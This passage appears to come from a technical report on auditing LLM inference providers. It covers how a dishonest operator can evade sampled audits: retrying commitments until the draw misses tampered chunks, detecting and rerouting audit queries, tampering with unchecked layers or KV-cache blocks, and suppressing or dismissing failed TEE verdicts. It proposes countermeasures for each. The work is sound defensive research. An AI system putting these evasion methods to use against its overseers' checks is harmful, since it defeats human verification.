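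The auditor also has to set the sample size independently. SLP's verifier computes the expected sample itself and rejects any proof that covers a different set of chunks. SLP keeps the second and fifth steps separate and accepts a challenge from outside, but it doesn't include the registration service, so users must build one.

### Retrying until the draw is favourable

Instead of using an outside challenge, the operator can compute one from its own commitment, for example by hashing it. Nobody has to wait or exchange messages, and anyone can repeat the calculation later. This technique, called the Fiat-Shamir method, is widely used for proofs in which a false claim has a negligible chance of passing. A small audit sample doesn't offer that protection, because it often misses the bad items.

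The operator can fabricate some numbers, compute the commitment and look at the resulting sample. If the sample includes a bad chunk, the operator changes the fabricated numbers slightly to get a new commitment and a new sample. The auditor sees only the final version. If a single draw misses every bad chunk with probability q, the operator needs 1/q attempts on average.

*Seal, Then Sample* tested this on GPT-2, a small model with 25 chunks besides the two that SLP always proves. The attacker fabricated the numbers passing between two chunks, which made both chunks bad.

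| Sample | Chance of exposure if the operator can't retry | Average attempts needed | Most attempts in 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1.11 | 3 |
| 3 | 23% | 1.35 | 5 |
| 5 | 37% | 1.64 | 6 |
| 10 | 65% | 3.00 | 16 |

One attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, because the attacker only has to recompute the commitment to the changed numbers, not rerun the model. With a sample of ten, which would otherwise have exposed the attacker 65 percent of the time, the attacker always escaped, taking less than 40 milliseconds on average and 0.2 seconds in the worst trial. When the challenge came from outside and the record stayed fixed, the attacker escaped 34 percent of 2,000 draws, close to the 35 percent the formula gives.

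Larger samples slow the attacker only slightly. Even if a sample missed the bad chunks only once in a million draws, a laptop making 80 attempts per second would need about three and a half hours, and a data centre operator has many faster machines. With a sample of three chunks out of 161, the first attempt nearly always succeeds. SLP's published speed measurements used challenges computed from the operator's commitment, so they don't show how the system performs in the secure order.

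### A challenge made from everyone's commitments

Combining commitments from several parties keeps any one of them from determining the result, but it may not solve the problem. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which independent computers each run a few layers of a model. One computer produces the results for its layers, and several others recompute them. The owners of the checking computers are paid, so they have a reason to skip the work and simply approve the results. To prevent this, each checking computer must post a Merkle root of its results on a blockchain, and a challenge then determines which of the numbers it has to reveal.

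In the security analysis, the challenge is the hash of all n posted roots:

R = H(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ).

The last participant to post a root can predict the sample, because they can read the other n − 1 roots and compute R for any root of their own before posting it. A participant who wants to be last can wait until just before the protocol's deadline for posting roots. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can predict the sample when committing, because R doesn't exist until all the roots are public, but this is true only of the other participants.

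Suppose 10 percent of the last participant's numbers are wrong and a single wrong number in the sample exposes the fabrication. By the paper's formula, a sample of 47 numbers has a 99 percent chance of including a wrong one. It misses them all with probability 0.9⁴⁷, or about 0.7 percent, so the participant needs about 140 attempts on average to get a sample that does. For each attempt, the participant slightly changes one fabricated number and recomputes a dozen or so hashes, so the whole search takes well under a second. The last participant has the same advantage as an operator whose own commitment determines the challenge.

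VeriLLM's protocol description uses a different challenge, based on a verifiable random function (VRF). A VRF is like a keyed hash that outsiders can check. The holder of the secret key can compute an output that looks random to everyone else, and a proof that it is the only valid output for that input. In VeriLLM, the scheduler, which is the program that assigns the work, holds the key. It computes the challenge from the task and all the posted roots, so the last participant can't test how different roots would change the challenge without the key.

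The scheduler, however, can predict what will be audited, and Wang and colleagues assume that it may be dishonest. If it colludes with the last participant, it can try different roots for that participant until the sample is harmless. The proof will be valid every time, because it shows only that the scheduler computed the output correctly from the roots, not how the last participant chose theirs. Hashing the roots together with a random value published after the deadline would prevent this, provided that neither the scheduler nor the participant can predict or influence that value.

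### Who can predict, bias and check the draw

The simplest way to get such a value is for the verifier to generate a random number. This is enough for a client who audits their own requests, because they only have to convince themselves. If the audit is also meant to convince other customers or a regulator, those parties have to trust that the verifier didn't choose the sample to protect or incriminate the provider.

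A randomness beacon doesn't require trust in any single party. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses a beacon called drand, which publishes a new value every three seconds. The independent organisations that run drand produce each value by jointly signing the round number. A minimum number of them must take part, so a smaller group can't compute the value early. Each round has only one valid signature, so they can't try several and publish the one they prefer.

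| Source of the challenge | Who can predict it | Who can bias it | Who can check it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the operator's commitment | The operator | The operator, by trying different commitments | Anyone |
| Hash of all participants' commitments | The last to commit | The last to commit | Anyone |
| The verifier's private random number | The verifier | The verifier | Nobody else can check that it was random |
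| VRF | The holder of the secret key | The key holder, if they can influence the input | Anyone with the public key |
| Beacon such as drand | Nobody, unless enough members collude | Nobody, by the design of the signatures | Anyone |

A VRF is useful when someone independent of the operator holds the key. An operator who holds the key can test commitments before registering one, just as with an ordinary hash.

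Karamuk and colleagues rule out RANDAO, the source of public random values built into the Ethereum blockchain, because the participants who act last in each period can bias the result. They have much the same advantage as the last contributor in VeriLLM.

### Beacon rounds and abandoned draws

Even a perfect beacon doesn't show when the operator committed. An operator who commits after seeing the beacon's value can prepare a record to suit it. NoCherry, a protocol by Karamuk and colleagues, addresses this. It lets the owner of a private data set, such as test questions for AI models, publish a sample and prove that they didn't pick it themselves.

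The owner hashes every item together with a secret random string, signs the list of hashes and sends it to several independent servers. The list includes the number of the beacon's current round, a. The beacon's value in round a + 2 will determine the sample. Each server notes the time and rejects the list if round a + 2 is less than a second away. A new round starts every three seconds, so the owner has between two and five seconds to reach all the servers.

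The signed round number keeps the servers from choosing different rounds. In a test without it, three servers each used the next round after the list arrived. When the arrivals were spread over 1.5 seconds, the servers chose different rounds in 30 of 60 trials, and different rounds almost always give different samples. With the number included, the servers all used the same round for each of the 807 lists they accepted. They accepted 97 percent of lists whose round number came from an accurate clock, and half of the confirmations arrived within 4.2 seconds. These tests used three servers on a local network, so a real deployment could be slower. An inference provider could return the answer immediately and register its commitment in the seconds that follow.

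NoCherry also has to deal with repeated attempts, because an owner could register several versions of the same data and publish only the most flattering sample. Suppose a data set has 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and each sample contains 100 items. One sample has a 35 percent chance of containing no bad items. If the owner secretly draws five samples, the chance that at least one contains no bad items rises to 88 percent.

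The servers therefore accept only one list under each name, and a name consists of the owner's public key, a label and a sequence number. Whoever relies on the audit fixes the name and the servers in advance and requires a confirmation from every server. If at least one server is honest, only one list can collect all the confirmations.

The owner still learns the sample as soon as the beacon publishes its value, and can abandon an unfavourable draw, blame a server that didn't respond and try again under a new name. To prevent this, the relying party asks the servers directly which lists they hold. If any server holds a list under the agreed name, that list counts as the audit, and the audit fails unless the owner completes it. This rule is strict enough that an honest owner also fails if one server breaks down at the wrong moment.

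For inference, the request's identifier can serve as the name. The client or auditor should assign it, because an operator who can invent new identifiers can also get new draws. Sampling can't determine what should happen when an operator sees an unfavourable draw and refuses to answer.

### What the operator can observe

Even if the challenge is unpredictable, the operator may be able to predict what will be audited from the auditor's past choices. In AFTUNE, the system by Jin and colleagues, the TEE that replays groups of layers is at the provider's site. The operator can see when the TEE starts and probably which groups it reads, since it loads its data from the provider's storage. If the client usually checks the early layers, the operator can tamper with the later ones.

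Jin and colleagues recommend starting the audit only after the provider has submitted all its commitments. This suits fine-tuning, which has a clear end. An inference service runs indefinitely, so a client would have to apply the rule to fixed periods, for instance by auditing Monday's requests on Tuesday. For clients who can't wait, they suggest changing the sampling strategy often or choosing all groups with equal probability. If the client makes a new uniform draw for each audit, past audits don't help the operator predict which groups the next one will cover. The client should also vary the times of the requests it audits, because an operator who notices that nobody audits requests made at night can cheat then.

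The provider might also recognise audits that send their own requests, though *IMMACULATE* assumes that it can't. When the auditor reveals itself after an answer, the provider can no longer change the committed scores, but it then knows which account belongs to the auditor, so the auditor needs a supply of new accounts. The auditor also needs questions that don't stand out. The paper's experiments used three public question sets, and a provider could easily keep a list of those questions.

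*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a provider that sends known audit questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Bruckner's test identifies models by their answers to everyday one-word questions, such as a request for a random number between 1 and 100, because models differ in which answers they give most often. The auditor writes new wordings for each audit, so the provider can't simply match them against a list. With about 120 questions, the error rate was 10.6 percent, both for accepting the wrong model and for rejecting the right one. Each question looks ordinary, but 120 from one account might stand out, so the auditor should probably spread them over several accounts and days.

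VeriLLM disguises its checks differently. The scheduler sends serving and checking tasks in the same format, so that a computer can't work carefully on one kind and skip the other. The computer can soon tell them apart, because a checking task processes the prompt and the finished answer in a single pass, while a serving task goes on to generate one token at a time. The disguise may still last long enough, because an owner who wants to skip the work has to decide before the pass begins.

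The most reliable way to hide an audit is to audit genuine requests. In AFTUNE and SLP, the client can pick a request that the operator has already answered and committed to, so the operator could not tell it apart from the others when answering it. IMMACULATE could do the same, since its server records every request and customers can ask for an audit themselves. The auditor then needs access to real prompts, which may be confidential, so customers will often have to audit their own requests.

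### Layers that nobody checks

If a verifier checks every layer with equal probability, much of its effort goes to layers where tampering has little effect. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a light verifier that runs without a GPU and checks only some of a model's layers. The system uses each layer's weights to compute a score that estimates how strongly changes to that layer affect the answer. The verifier then selects the stretch of layers with the highest total score that its budget allows.

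The scores depend only on the weights, so a provider can compute them too and work out which layers the verifier never checks. Baser and colleagues tested a provider with this knowledge. In some runs the verifier always used the fixed selection, in others it chose a stretch of layers at random, and in the rest it switched between the two with a set probability.

| Share of audits that use the fixed selection | Attacks that escape | Attacks that escape and change the answer |
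|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.82% | 10.62% |
| 25% | 22.86% | 6.80% |
| 50% | 35.12% | 5.38% |
| 75% | 62.70% | 4.16% |
| 100% | 100% | 3.98% |

With the fixed selection, every attack escaped detection, but few changed the answer, because the unchecked layers had little influence on it. A client who cares only about the answers in this test would prefer the fixed selection, but it would not suit a client who wants the model they paid for, since the provider can replace the unchecked layers with cheaper ones indefinitely. The 3.98 percent depends on the attacks that Baser and colleagues tried. A provider with weeks to study layers that nobody will check might find more harmful changes.

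Using the fixed selection half the time seems better. The share of harmful attacks that escape rises only from 3.98 to 5.38 percent, while the share of all attacks that escape falls from 100 to 35 percent. Every layer also has some chance of being checked. If a random selection includes a given layer 20 percent of the time, the half-and-half mixture checks it in at least 10 percent of audits, even if the provider knows the rule. The verifier must choose after the provider commits, as with any other challenge.

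Focusing audits on certain parts is more effective when the attack can't avoid them. Jin and colleagues consider a provider that poisons 10 percent of the examples used to fine-tune a model. Checking 20 percent of all blocks at random detects the poisoning 36 percent of the time, while checking only 10 percent of the blocks that receive the training data detects it 98 percent of the time. Knowing the rule doesn't help the provider much, because poisoned examples have to enter through those blocks. SLP always checks the chunks next to the prompt and the answer for a similar reason. These checks reveal any change made to the answer after the proof, although the provider can still fabricate numbers in the chunks between them.

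### Sampling cache blocks

Sampling works poorly for a KV cache because tampering can be very small. Substituting a cheaper model usually affects many layers, but changing one number in one cache block can be enough to change an answer. For Qwen3-8B, a context of 32,768 tokens has 2,048 blocks. A verifier that checks 20 of them finds a single altered block about 1 percent of the time. To find it 95 percent of the time in one audit, the verifier would have to check 1,946 blocks, which is little less work than checking them all.

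Shared blocks give the verifier more chances to catch tampering, because an altered block stays in use across requests. Suppose the verifier audits 1 percent of requests and checks 20 of the 2,048 blocks each time. On average, about 10,000 requests will have used an altered shared block before an audit finds it. At the 3.8 percent rate that Yamamoto and Matsuura measured on multiple-choice questions, almost 400 of those requests will have received a wrong answer. Sampling blocks after the GPU has used them can expose the tampering and limit how long it lasts, but the earlier answers will have already been sent.

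The verifier does better if it always checks the blocks that many requests share. If the system prompt fills 20 blocks and the verifier checks all of them in every audited request, it finds the altered block after about 100 requests on average, when only about four answers have been wrong. An operator who knows this rule will instead tamper with the blocks of individual conversations, which affects far fewer people. The verifier should still add a few random blocks to every audit, so that changing any block risks detection.

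These figures assume that the audit recomputes committed results or reads a protected record of writes, because comparing hashes misses numbers that the operator changed and then restored before the check.

The operator must also commit to each block before the challenge, because retrying takes even less computation with a cache than in the GPT-2 test. If the challenge were a hash of the cache's Merkle root, an operator could change the last few bits of an already altered block, then recompute the end of that block's hash and the 11 tree levels above it. This takes microseconds, so an operator could test tens of thousands of samples in a second. A service that stores shared blocks for hours should register the root when it first computes the blocks, then register only additions and replacements.

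A verifier could also draw the sample before the GPU reads the blocks, which would keep the GPU from using any altered block that the check finds. A beacon with a new value every three seconds is too slow for this, since the model generates many tokens in that time. A TEE can draw its own random numbers immediately, but a sample of 20 blocks out of 2,048 would still miss a single altered block 99 times out of 100. When a wrong answer would do serious harm, the verifier should check every block that the answer depends on. Random audits are better suited to finding providers that tamper often.

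## Whether a failed check can be hidden

Checking the right data at a time the operator couldn't predict is useless if the client never learns the result. A TEE can sign the result with a key the operator doesn't have, so the operator can't change a failure into a pass. But the operator still supplies the TEE's processor time, network connection and electricity, and can cut off any of them before the result reaches the client.

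Asad and colleagues note that AMD's SEV-SNP doesn't guarantee availability, because no design can enforce it against someone who can turn the machine off. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) reaches the same result with a formal model of AMD's technology. In the model, the host can always take the processor back from a virtual machine, but nothing guarantees that the virtual machine ever runs.

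*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses a small program in TrustZone, the TEE in many Arm processors. The untrusted side makes three calls, and each call can deliver the request, ask for the answer or do neither, which gives 27 possible sequences. In the seven sequences that deliver the request before asking for the answer, the program answers correctly. In the other 20 it stops without answering, so the untrusted side can prevent an answer but can't cause a wrong one.

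### Five ways to hide a failure

Suppose a firm's payment software asks a model whether to pay an invoice. The correct answer is "no", but someone has altered the KV cache and the model answers "yes". A TEE would detect this. An operator who wants the wrong answer to stand has five options:

1. Never call the verifier, and return the answer as if no check were due.
2. Stop the verifier before it finishes, and report a crash.
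3. Let the verifier finish, and drop its message.
4. Send the client a genuine success verdict from an earlier request.
5. Pass on the alarm, but dismiss it as a rounding error.

Honest providers sometimes do several of these things by accident. A software update can make the provider's system skip the call to the verifier, a power failure can stop the verifier, and the network can lose the verifier's message. The client can't tell from a missing verdict whether anyone meant to hide something, so its protection can't depend on knowing the cause.

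### A verdict that fits only one answer

The client can protect itself by accepting an answer only if it comes with a valid signature from the verifier. The verifier signs only after the check has passed, so the client treats a missing signature as a failure. The signature covers five values.

| Value | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | A hash of the prompt and a random number that the client chose | Use of a verdict on another request |
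| Answer hash | The hash of "no" | Replacing the answer after the check |
| Model version | The hash of the approved weights | A check against an older or cheaper model |
| Sequence number | 42 | An unnoticed gap in the records |
| Expiry | 12:05 | Use of a correct verdict after it has become outdated |

In the invoice example, the TEE finds the error and signs nothing. The operator still has a signed "yes" from request 17, which was about a different invoice. If the operator reuses it, the signature is valid and the answer hash matches, but the request identifier belongs to the earlier prompt, so the payment software rejects the answer.

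The identifier has to depend on the prompt. If it were only a random number, the operator could give the verifier a harmless invoice under the same number and get a signed "yes" for it.

A fresh identifier already prevents the reuse of old verdicts, so the sequence number mainly helps auditors notice missing ones. An auditor who finds verdicts 41 and 43 in the client's records can ask what happened to 42. The client should assign the numbers, because if the verifier numbered the requests it received, a request that never reached it would leave no gap.

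The client should also choose the expiry time and check it against its own clock, because a verifier on the operator's machine may have no other source of time. Late verdicts are a problem even when correct. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), which concerns vehicles that request actions from roadside equipment, describes a correct approval that arrives too late for the action to be useful. The equipment safely refuses the action, but the vehicle doesn't get the service it needed.

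| What the operator does | What the client receives | What protects the client |
|---|---|---|
| Never calls the verifier | An answer without a signature | Failing closed |
| Stops the verifier | No signature before the deadline | Failing closed, with a deadline |
| Drops the verdict | No signature before the deadline | Failing closed, with a deadline |
| Resends an old success | A valid signature over the wrong values | The request identifier, and often the answer hash or expiry |
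| Dismisses the alarm | An explanation without a signature | Failing closed for this answer, and rules for re-checking that both sides agreed on beforehand |

This protection fails if the client ever accepts unsigned answers. If it accepts them while the verifier is down, for example, a dishonest operator has a reason to take the verifier down. The software that checks the signature must also come from someone other than the provider, because a provider that supplies its own chat website or app could leave the check out.

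### Signing an answer that arrives in pieces

Most chat services stream their answers, so the user reads the beginning before the model has written the end. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a way to attach signatures to such answers without changing the rest of the service's messages. Each piece of the answer, or chunk, extends a chain of hashes. In simplified form,

c₀ = H(request), cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, H(i, chunk i)).

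Suppose the model answers in three chunks: "Pay the invoice", "only after the supplier" and "has confirmed the new account number." The last message contains a signature over c₃ and the number of chunks. If the operator removes or changes the second chunk, the client computes a different c₃ and the signature doesn't match.

Cutting the stream short is harder to notice. If the connection breaks after the first chunk, the client has a genuine piece of text that reads like a complete instruction to pay. Only the missing final signature shows that the text is incomplete. AEX therefore defines several states that the client's software can tell apart.

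| What arrives | State in AEX | What a strict client can do |
|---|---|---|
| All chunks and a valid final signature | Complete and verified | Act on the answer |
| A signed beginning, with more still expected | Verified beginning | Display it |
| A signed beginning, then no valid ending | Cut short after a verified beginning | Display it with a warning |
| Some chunks but no valid signature | Cut short without verification | Reject it |
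| Chunks that contradict the signature | Tampered with | Reject it and keep the evidence |
| A signature whose public key the client can't obtain | Key unavailable | Reject it |

The last column shows one possible policy. If a client accepted answers when the key was unavailable, an operator could suppress verification by blocking the server that publishes the keys.

The signatures partway through the answer, which Guan calls checkpoints, reduce the wait. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds. A client that waits for the final signature shows nothing until then, but with a checkpoint every 50 tokens it can show the first part after about one second. If a gateway rewrites the answer on the way, for example to remove personal data, AEX forbids checkpoints because they no longer match the text, so the client has to wait for the end.

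A client can also set AEX's "required" flag to ask the service to return an error if it can't supply a signature. The request hash doesn't cover this flag, so an intermediary could remove it. The client therefore has to remember that it asked for a signature and reject an unsigned answer.

In Guan's prototype, checking these signatures took a median of 0.5 milliseconds for an ordinary answer and 0.8 milliseconds for a stream with checkpoints. The tests ran on one computer with a simulated model.

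An AEX signature shows only that a particular signer linked an answer to a request. It doesn't show which model ran or whether the computation was correct, and a dishonest signer can sign anything. A TEE could use AEX's format for its verdicts if it signed a checkpoint only after checking the text so far. VeriAttn checks each step before the model continues, so it could sign checkpoints almost immediately. AFTUNE's replays are slower, so its checkpoints would arrive long after the text.

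### Withholding an answer or reporting afterwards

A service can hold each answer until the verdict arrives, or deliver it at once and report problems later.

| | Withhold until the verdict | Report after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Every answer waits for its check | No extra delay |
| Availability if the verifier fails | The service stops | The service continues unchecked |
| Harm from a wrong answer | The client never uses it | The client may already have acted on it |
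| What a dishonest operator gains by suppressing the verdict | Nothing, because the client rejects the answer | The wrong answer stays in use |

*Seal, Then Sample* simulates late reporting. A small service answered twelve requests in three groups and returned the answers before the proofs. Each group's proof took between 109 and 140 seconds to produce. The verifier rejected a group in which the service had changed one word after the proof was ready. At ten requests per second, a service with a two-minute delay would release about 1,200 further answers before the first alarm.

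*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a general system for detecting misbehaviour after it happens. According to the paper, detection is not enough when a fault has serious, irreversible effects, such as a cash machine paying out money. The same reasoning favours withholding an LLM's answer when it would trigger a large payment.

The verifier's reliability matters more when answers are withheld until it signs them. If it fails to respond to one request in 1,000, a service with a million requests a day withholds 1,000 good answers daily. Accepting a signature from either of two verifiers that fail independently reduces this to about one a day, but an attacker then needs to corrupt only one of them. Requiring both signatures is safer but withholds about 2,000 good answers a day.

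Karamuk and colleagues found the same problem in NoCherry, which requires a confirmation from every server on a list. With accurate clocks and three servers, 14 of 140 honest attempts failed to collect all three confirmations. All 14 failures occurred when the researchers made the servers receive the data at least 2.5 seconds apart.

### Deadlines and regular status messages

Without a deadline, an operator can claim that a missing verdict is only delayed. AttestLLM, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a trusted timer that stops the model if no response arrives in time. A server operator could stop such a timer along with the TEE, so the client has to enforce the deadline with its own clock.

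PeerReview distinguishes silence from proven misbehaviour. Each computer keeps a chained log of its messages, and other computers, called witnesses, replay the log on a reference copy of the software. If the results differ, the witnesses declare the computer "exposed" and can show the evidence to anyone. If the computer doesn't respond, they declare it only "suspected", because a slow network could have the same effect. It can clear itself by responding, and the others can refuse to deal with it until then.

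The witnesses also settle disputes about whether a message arrived. Applied to an LLM provider, the procedure would work as follows:

1. The client asks the provider to open part of a committed record and gets no response.
2. The client sends the same demand to the witnesses, along with the provider's signed commitment.
3. The witnesses check the commitment and forward the demand.
4. If the provider responds, the witnesses pass on the response and the suspicion ends.
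5. If the deadline passes, each witness signs a statement that the provider didn't respond.

A client can't falsely claim that the provider refused, because the provider can always respond through the witnesses. This requires at least one honest witness. If each of eight witnesses has an independent 20 percent chance of being dishonest, the chance that all eight are dishonest is about 1 in 400,000.

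Silence is easier to notice if the verifier sends signed messages even when it has nothing to report. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, has a similar rule for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. If a log receives no entries during a set period, it must sign its unchanged contents again with a new timestamp.

An inference verifier could send such a message every minute, listing how many requests it received, how many passed and how many failed. If the clients' records show 1,000 requests and the verifier reports 940, 60 never reached it. Comparing the counts would reveal this even in a service that delivers answers before the verdicts.

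The operator must not be able to prepare status messages in advance. If the verifier takes the time from the operator's machine, the operator can set the clock forward, collect an hour of favourable messages and then switch the verifier off. Including the latest value from a public randomness beacon in each message prevents this, because nobody knows the value before it is published. Even a genuine message describes only the moment when the verifier signed it. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* makes this point about periodic integrity checks, where "trusted" can mean only that the machine was trustworthy at some moment within the allowed interval.

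Sending the verdict over several network paths helps if the operator doesn't control all of them. A TEE inside the operator's server has only the connections that the server provides, while a replay server at another site can have its own. The TEE can still make selective suppression harder by encrypting its verdicts, making them the same length and sending them at fixed times, so that the operator can't tell failures from passes. In the earlier example, where an audit has a 12.5 percent chance of catching the tampering, the operator would then have to drop the verdict on every tampered request instead of one in eight, which produces eight times as many gaps.

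### Logs that several observers compare

If the operator keeps the records, it can delete a failure later. An append-only log prevents this by combining all its entries into a Merkle tree and publishing a signed root whenever it grows. Suppose the first four verdicts have the root k and three later ones have the root l. The root of all seven is then

H(k, l).

An observer who saved k needs only l to check that the new tree still contains the first four verdicts unchanged. If the operator has removed a failure from those four, their root is no longer k, and with a secure hash function the operator can't find an l that combines with k to give the new tree's root.

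New entries don't appear in the tree immediately. In Certificate Transparency, the log returns a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed time. The log may also show visitors a root as old as this limit, so an entry can stay hidden for twice the limit, as Laurie and colleagues point out. With a one-day limit, a verdict from Monday noon might not be visible until Wednesday noon. A log of inference verdicts would need a much shorter limit.

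A dishonest log can also keep two versions, showing the failure to the auditor but not to the customers. Each version grows consistently, so an observer who sees only one won't notice. If the observers compare roots, two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove the log is dishonest. Laurie and colleagues mention this comparison but don't specify how to do it, and they advise treating each log as a trusted third party in the meantime.

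PeerReview includes this comparison. Its computers forward the signed log states they receive to witnesses, which request all entries between the earliest and latest states. A computer that keeps two versions of its log can't produce one sequence of entries that fits both. In an inference service, clients could likewise forward the roots they receive to several independent observers.

A log can't show a verdict that nobody submitted, so the client should register each request it wants audited in the log before sending it to the provider. The entry stays open until someone adds an outcome, which makes a missing verdict as visible as a failed one. The log should contain only hashes computed with a secret random number. Otherwise, anyone could discover a short answer by hashing "yes" and "no" and comparing the results with the log.

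### Refusal as an outcome

An operator who sees that an audit sample would expose tampering can refuse to open the commitment. Suppose again that the operator tampers with one of 32 layers on every request and the auditor checks four. The operator refuses only the 12.5 percent of audits that would fail, so every completed audit passes. If the auditor also counts refusals, it would find about 12 or 13 in 100 audits, whereas an honest provider that misses one deadline in 1,000 would have about a 10 percent chance of missing any.

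The rules should therefore give every audit one of three outcomes (passed, failed or refused) and set the consequence of each in advance. NoCherry counts a selected item as failed if the owner doesn't open it, and Karamuk and colleagues note that standards for financial audits do the same with items an auditor can't examine. *Seal, Then Sample* treats refusal as a separate outcome and leaves the penalty to whoever runs the service. It also warns that its calculation of a deterrent penalty doesn't hold if nobody enforces the deadlines.

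The penalty for refusing a check must be as large as the penalty for failing one. In the earlier example with a 3/161 chance of exposure, deterring cheating required a penalty of at least 54 times the gain from it. If the penalty for refusing is only ten times the gain, a cheating provider will refuse whenever the sample would expose it. Its expected loss is then 10 × 3/161, or about 0.19 times the gain, so cheating is still profitable.

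Unrecorded refusals also let the operator try again. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that when the chance of exposure is 10 percent, deterring cheating requires a penalty of at least nine times the gain. If the operator can secretly make five attempts and keep the best one, the penalty must be at least 99,999 times the gain. This is another reason to allow only one registered commitment per request.

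A strict penalty would be unfair to an honest provider whose storage server was down for an hour. The auditor can avoid this by allowing a second, longer deadline. Because the commitment and the sample are already fixed, the extra time doesn't help a dishonest provider change the result.

The rules must also require the provider to keep its records, or it could claim to have deleted them. AFTUNE stored 0.9 to 3.2 MB per request for Qwen3-14B. At that rate, a million requests a day would produce 27 to 96 TB of records in 30 days, and longer requests would need much more. To limit storage, the rules can set a date after which the provider may delete records that nobody has challenged. They can treat any earlier loss as a refusal.

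### One hundred false alarms a day

PeerReview never exposes an honest computer as faulty, but this guarantee requires software that always gives the same result for the same input. GPU inference often doesn't. *Seal, Then Sample* repeated inferences with the same model and input, and the tokens differed in 4 of 20 comparisons. At that rate, a rule requiring identical tokens would raise 200,000 false alarms in a million audits of honest computers.

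A tolerance for rounding errors reduces this number. But even if only one honest audit in 10,000 fails, a million audits a day still produce

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

false alarms. If one case of tampering also raises an alarm that day, 100 of the 101 alarms are false. An operator who dismisses them all as noise is right 99 percent of the time, and the real failure disappears among the others.

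The provider and its auditors therefore have to agree on the response before the first alarm. If the provider can choose a wider tolerance or a different reference machine afterwards, it may find a combination that makes the mismatch look normal. A workable set of rules could be:

1. The verifier records every alarm in the log before anyone investigates it.
2. A machine outside the provider's control repeats the check on the same committed record, with the method, software version and tolerance that the rules specify.
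3. If the second check passes, the log shows the alarm as cleared. If it fails, or the provider doesn't supply the data in time, the audit counts as failed.
4. Auditors count all alarms, including cleared ones, by machine, model version and shared prompt. A count above a set limit triggers an investigation.

If the second check also fails one honest audit in 10,000, independently of the first, an honest audit will fail both only once in 100 days. But the checks may not be independent, because repeating the same test on the same hardware can produce the same mismatch when two possible tokens are almost tied. The second check should therefore use a different method, such as comparing results from inside the model instead of tokens.

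A second check can also miss real tampering. If each check independently detects 90 percent of cases, requiring both to detect tampering confirms only 81 percent of cases. This is one reason to keep a record of alarms that the second check clears.

Counting alarms by machine shows which ones are likely to share a cause. If 1,000 machines share the audits equally, each averages 0.1 false alarms a day. If false alarms are independent, an honest machine somewhere in the service would have four or more in one day about once in 260 days. A machine with a damaged cache block that makes 1 percent of its audits fail would have about ten alarms a day.

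A limit on the total number of alarms is much weaker. Honest daily totals vary by about ten around the average of 100, so an honest provider would rarely exceed a limit of 130. A dishonest provider could then add 20 alarms on most days and stay within the limit. If the service audits 1 percent of its requests and every audit of a tampered answer raises an alarm, those 20 alarms correspond to 2,000 tampered answers. The auditor has to check each alarm again to detect this tampering.

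### An operator willing to shut down

Signatures, deadlines and logs cannot force an operator to provide a service. An operator who would rather shut down than be caught can switch off the models, the verifiers and the storage. The public log would still contain the commitments and the unanswered challenges, but nobody could open the commitments if the operator had the only copy of the data. An operator can also refuse particular customers or topics while serving everyone else correctly, and the records can show a pattern of refusals but not the reason.

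Asad and colleagues recommend measures for availability such as spare machines, several cloud providers and service contracts. With an open-weight model, a client can arrange for a second provider to run the same version. With a secret model, this is possible only if the owner licenses it to someone else. A third party can at least hold encrypted copies of the audit records and the means to decrypt them, so that an investigation can continue after the operator has shut down.
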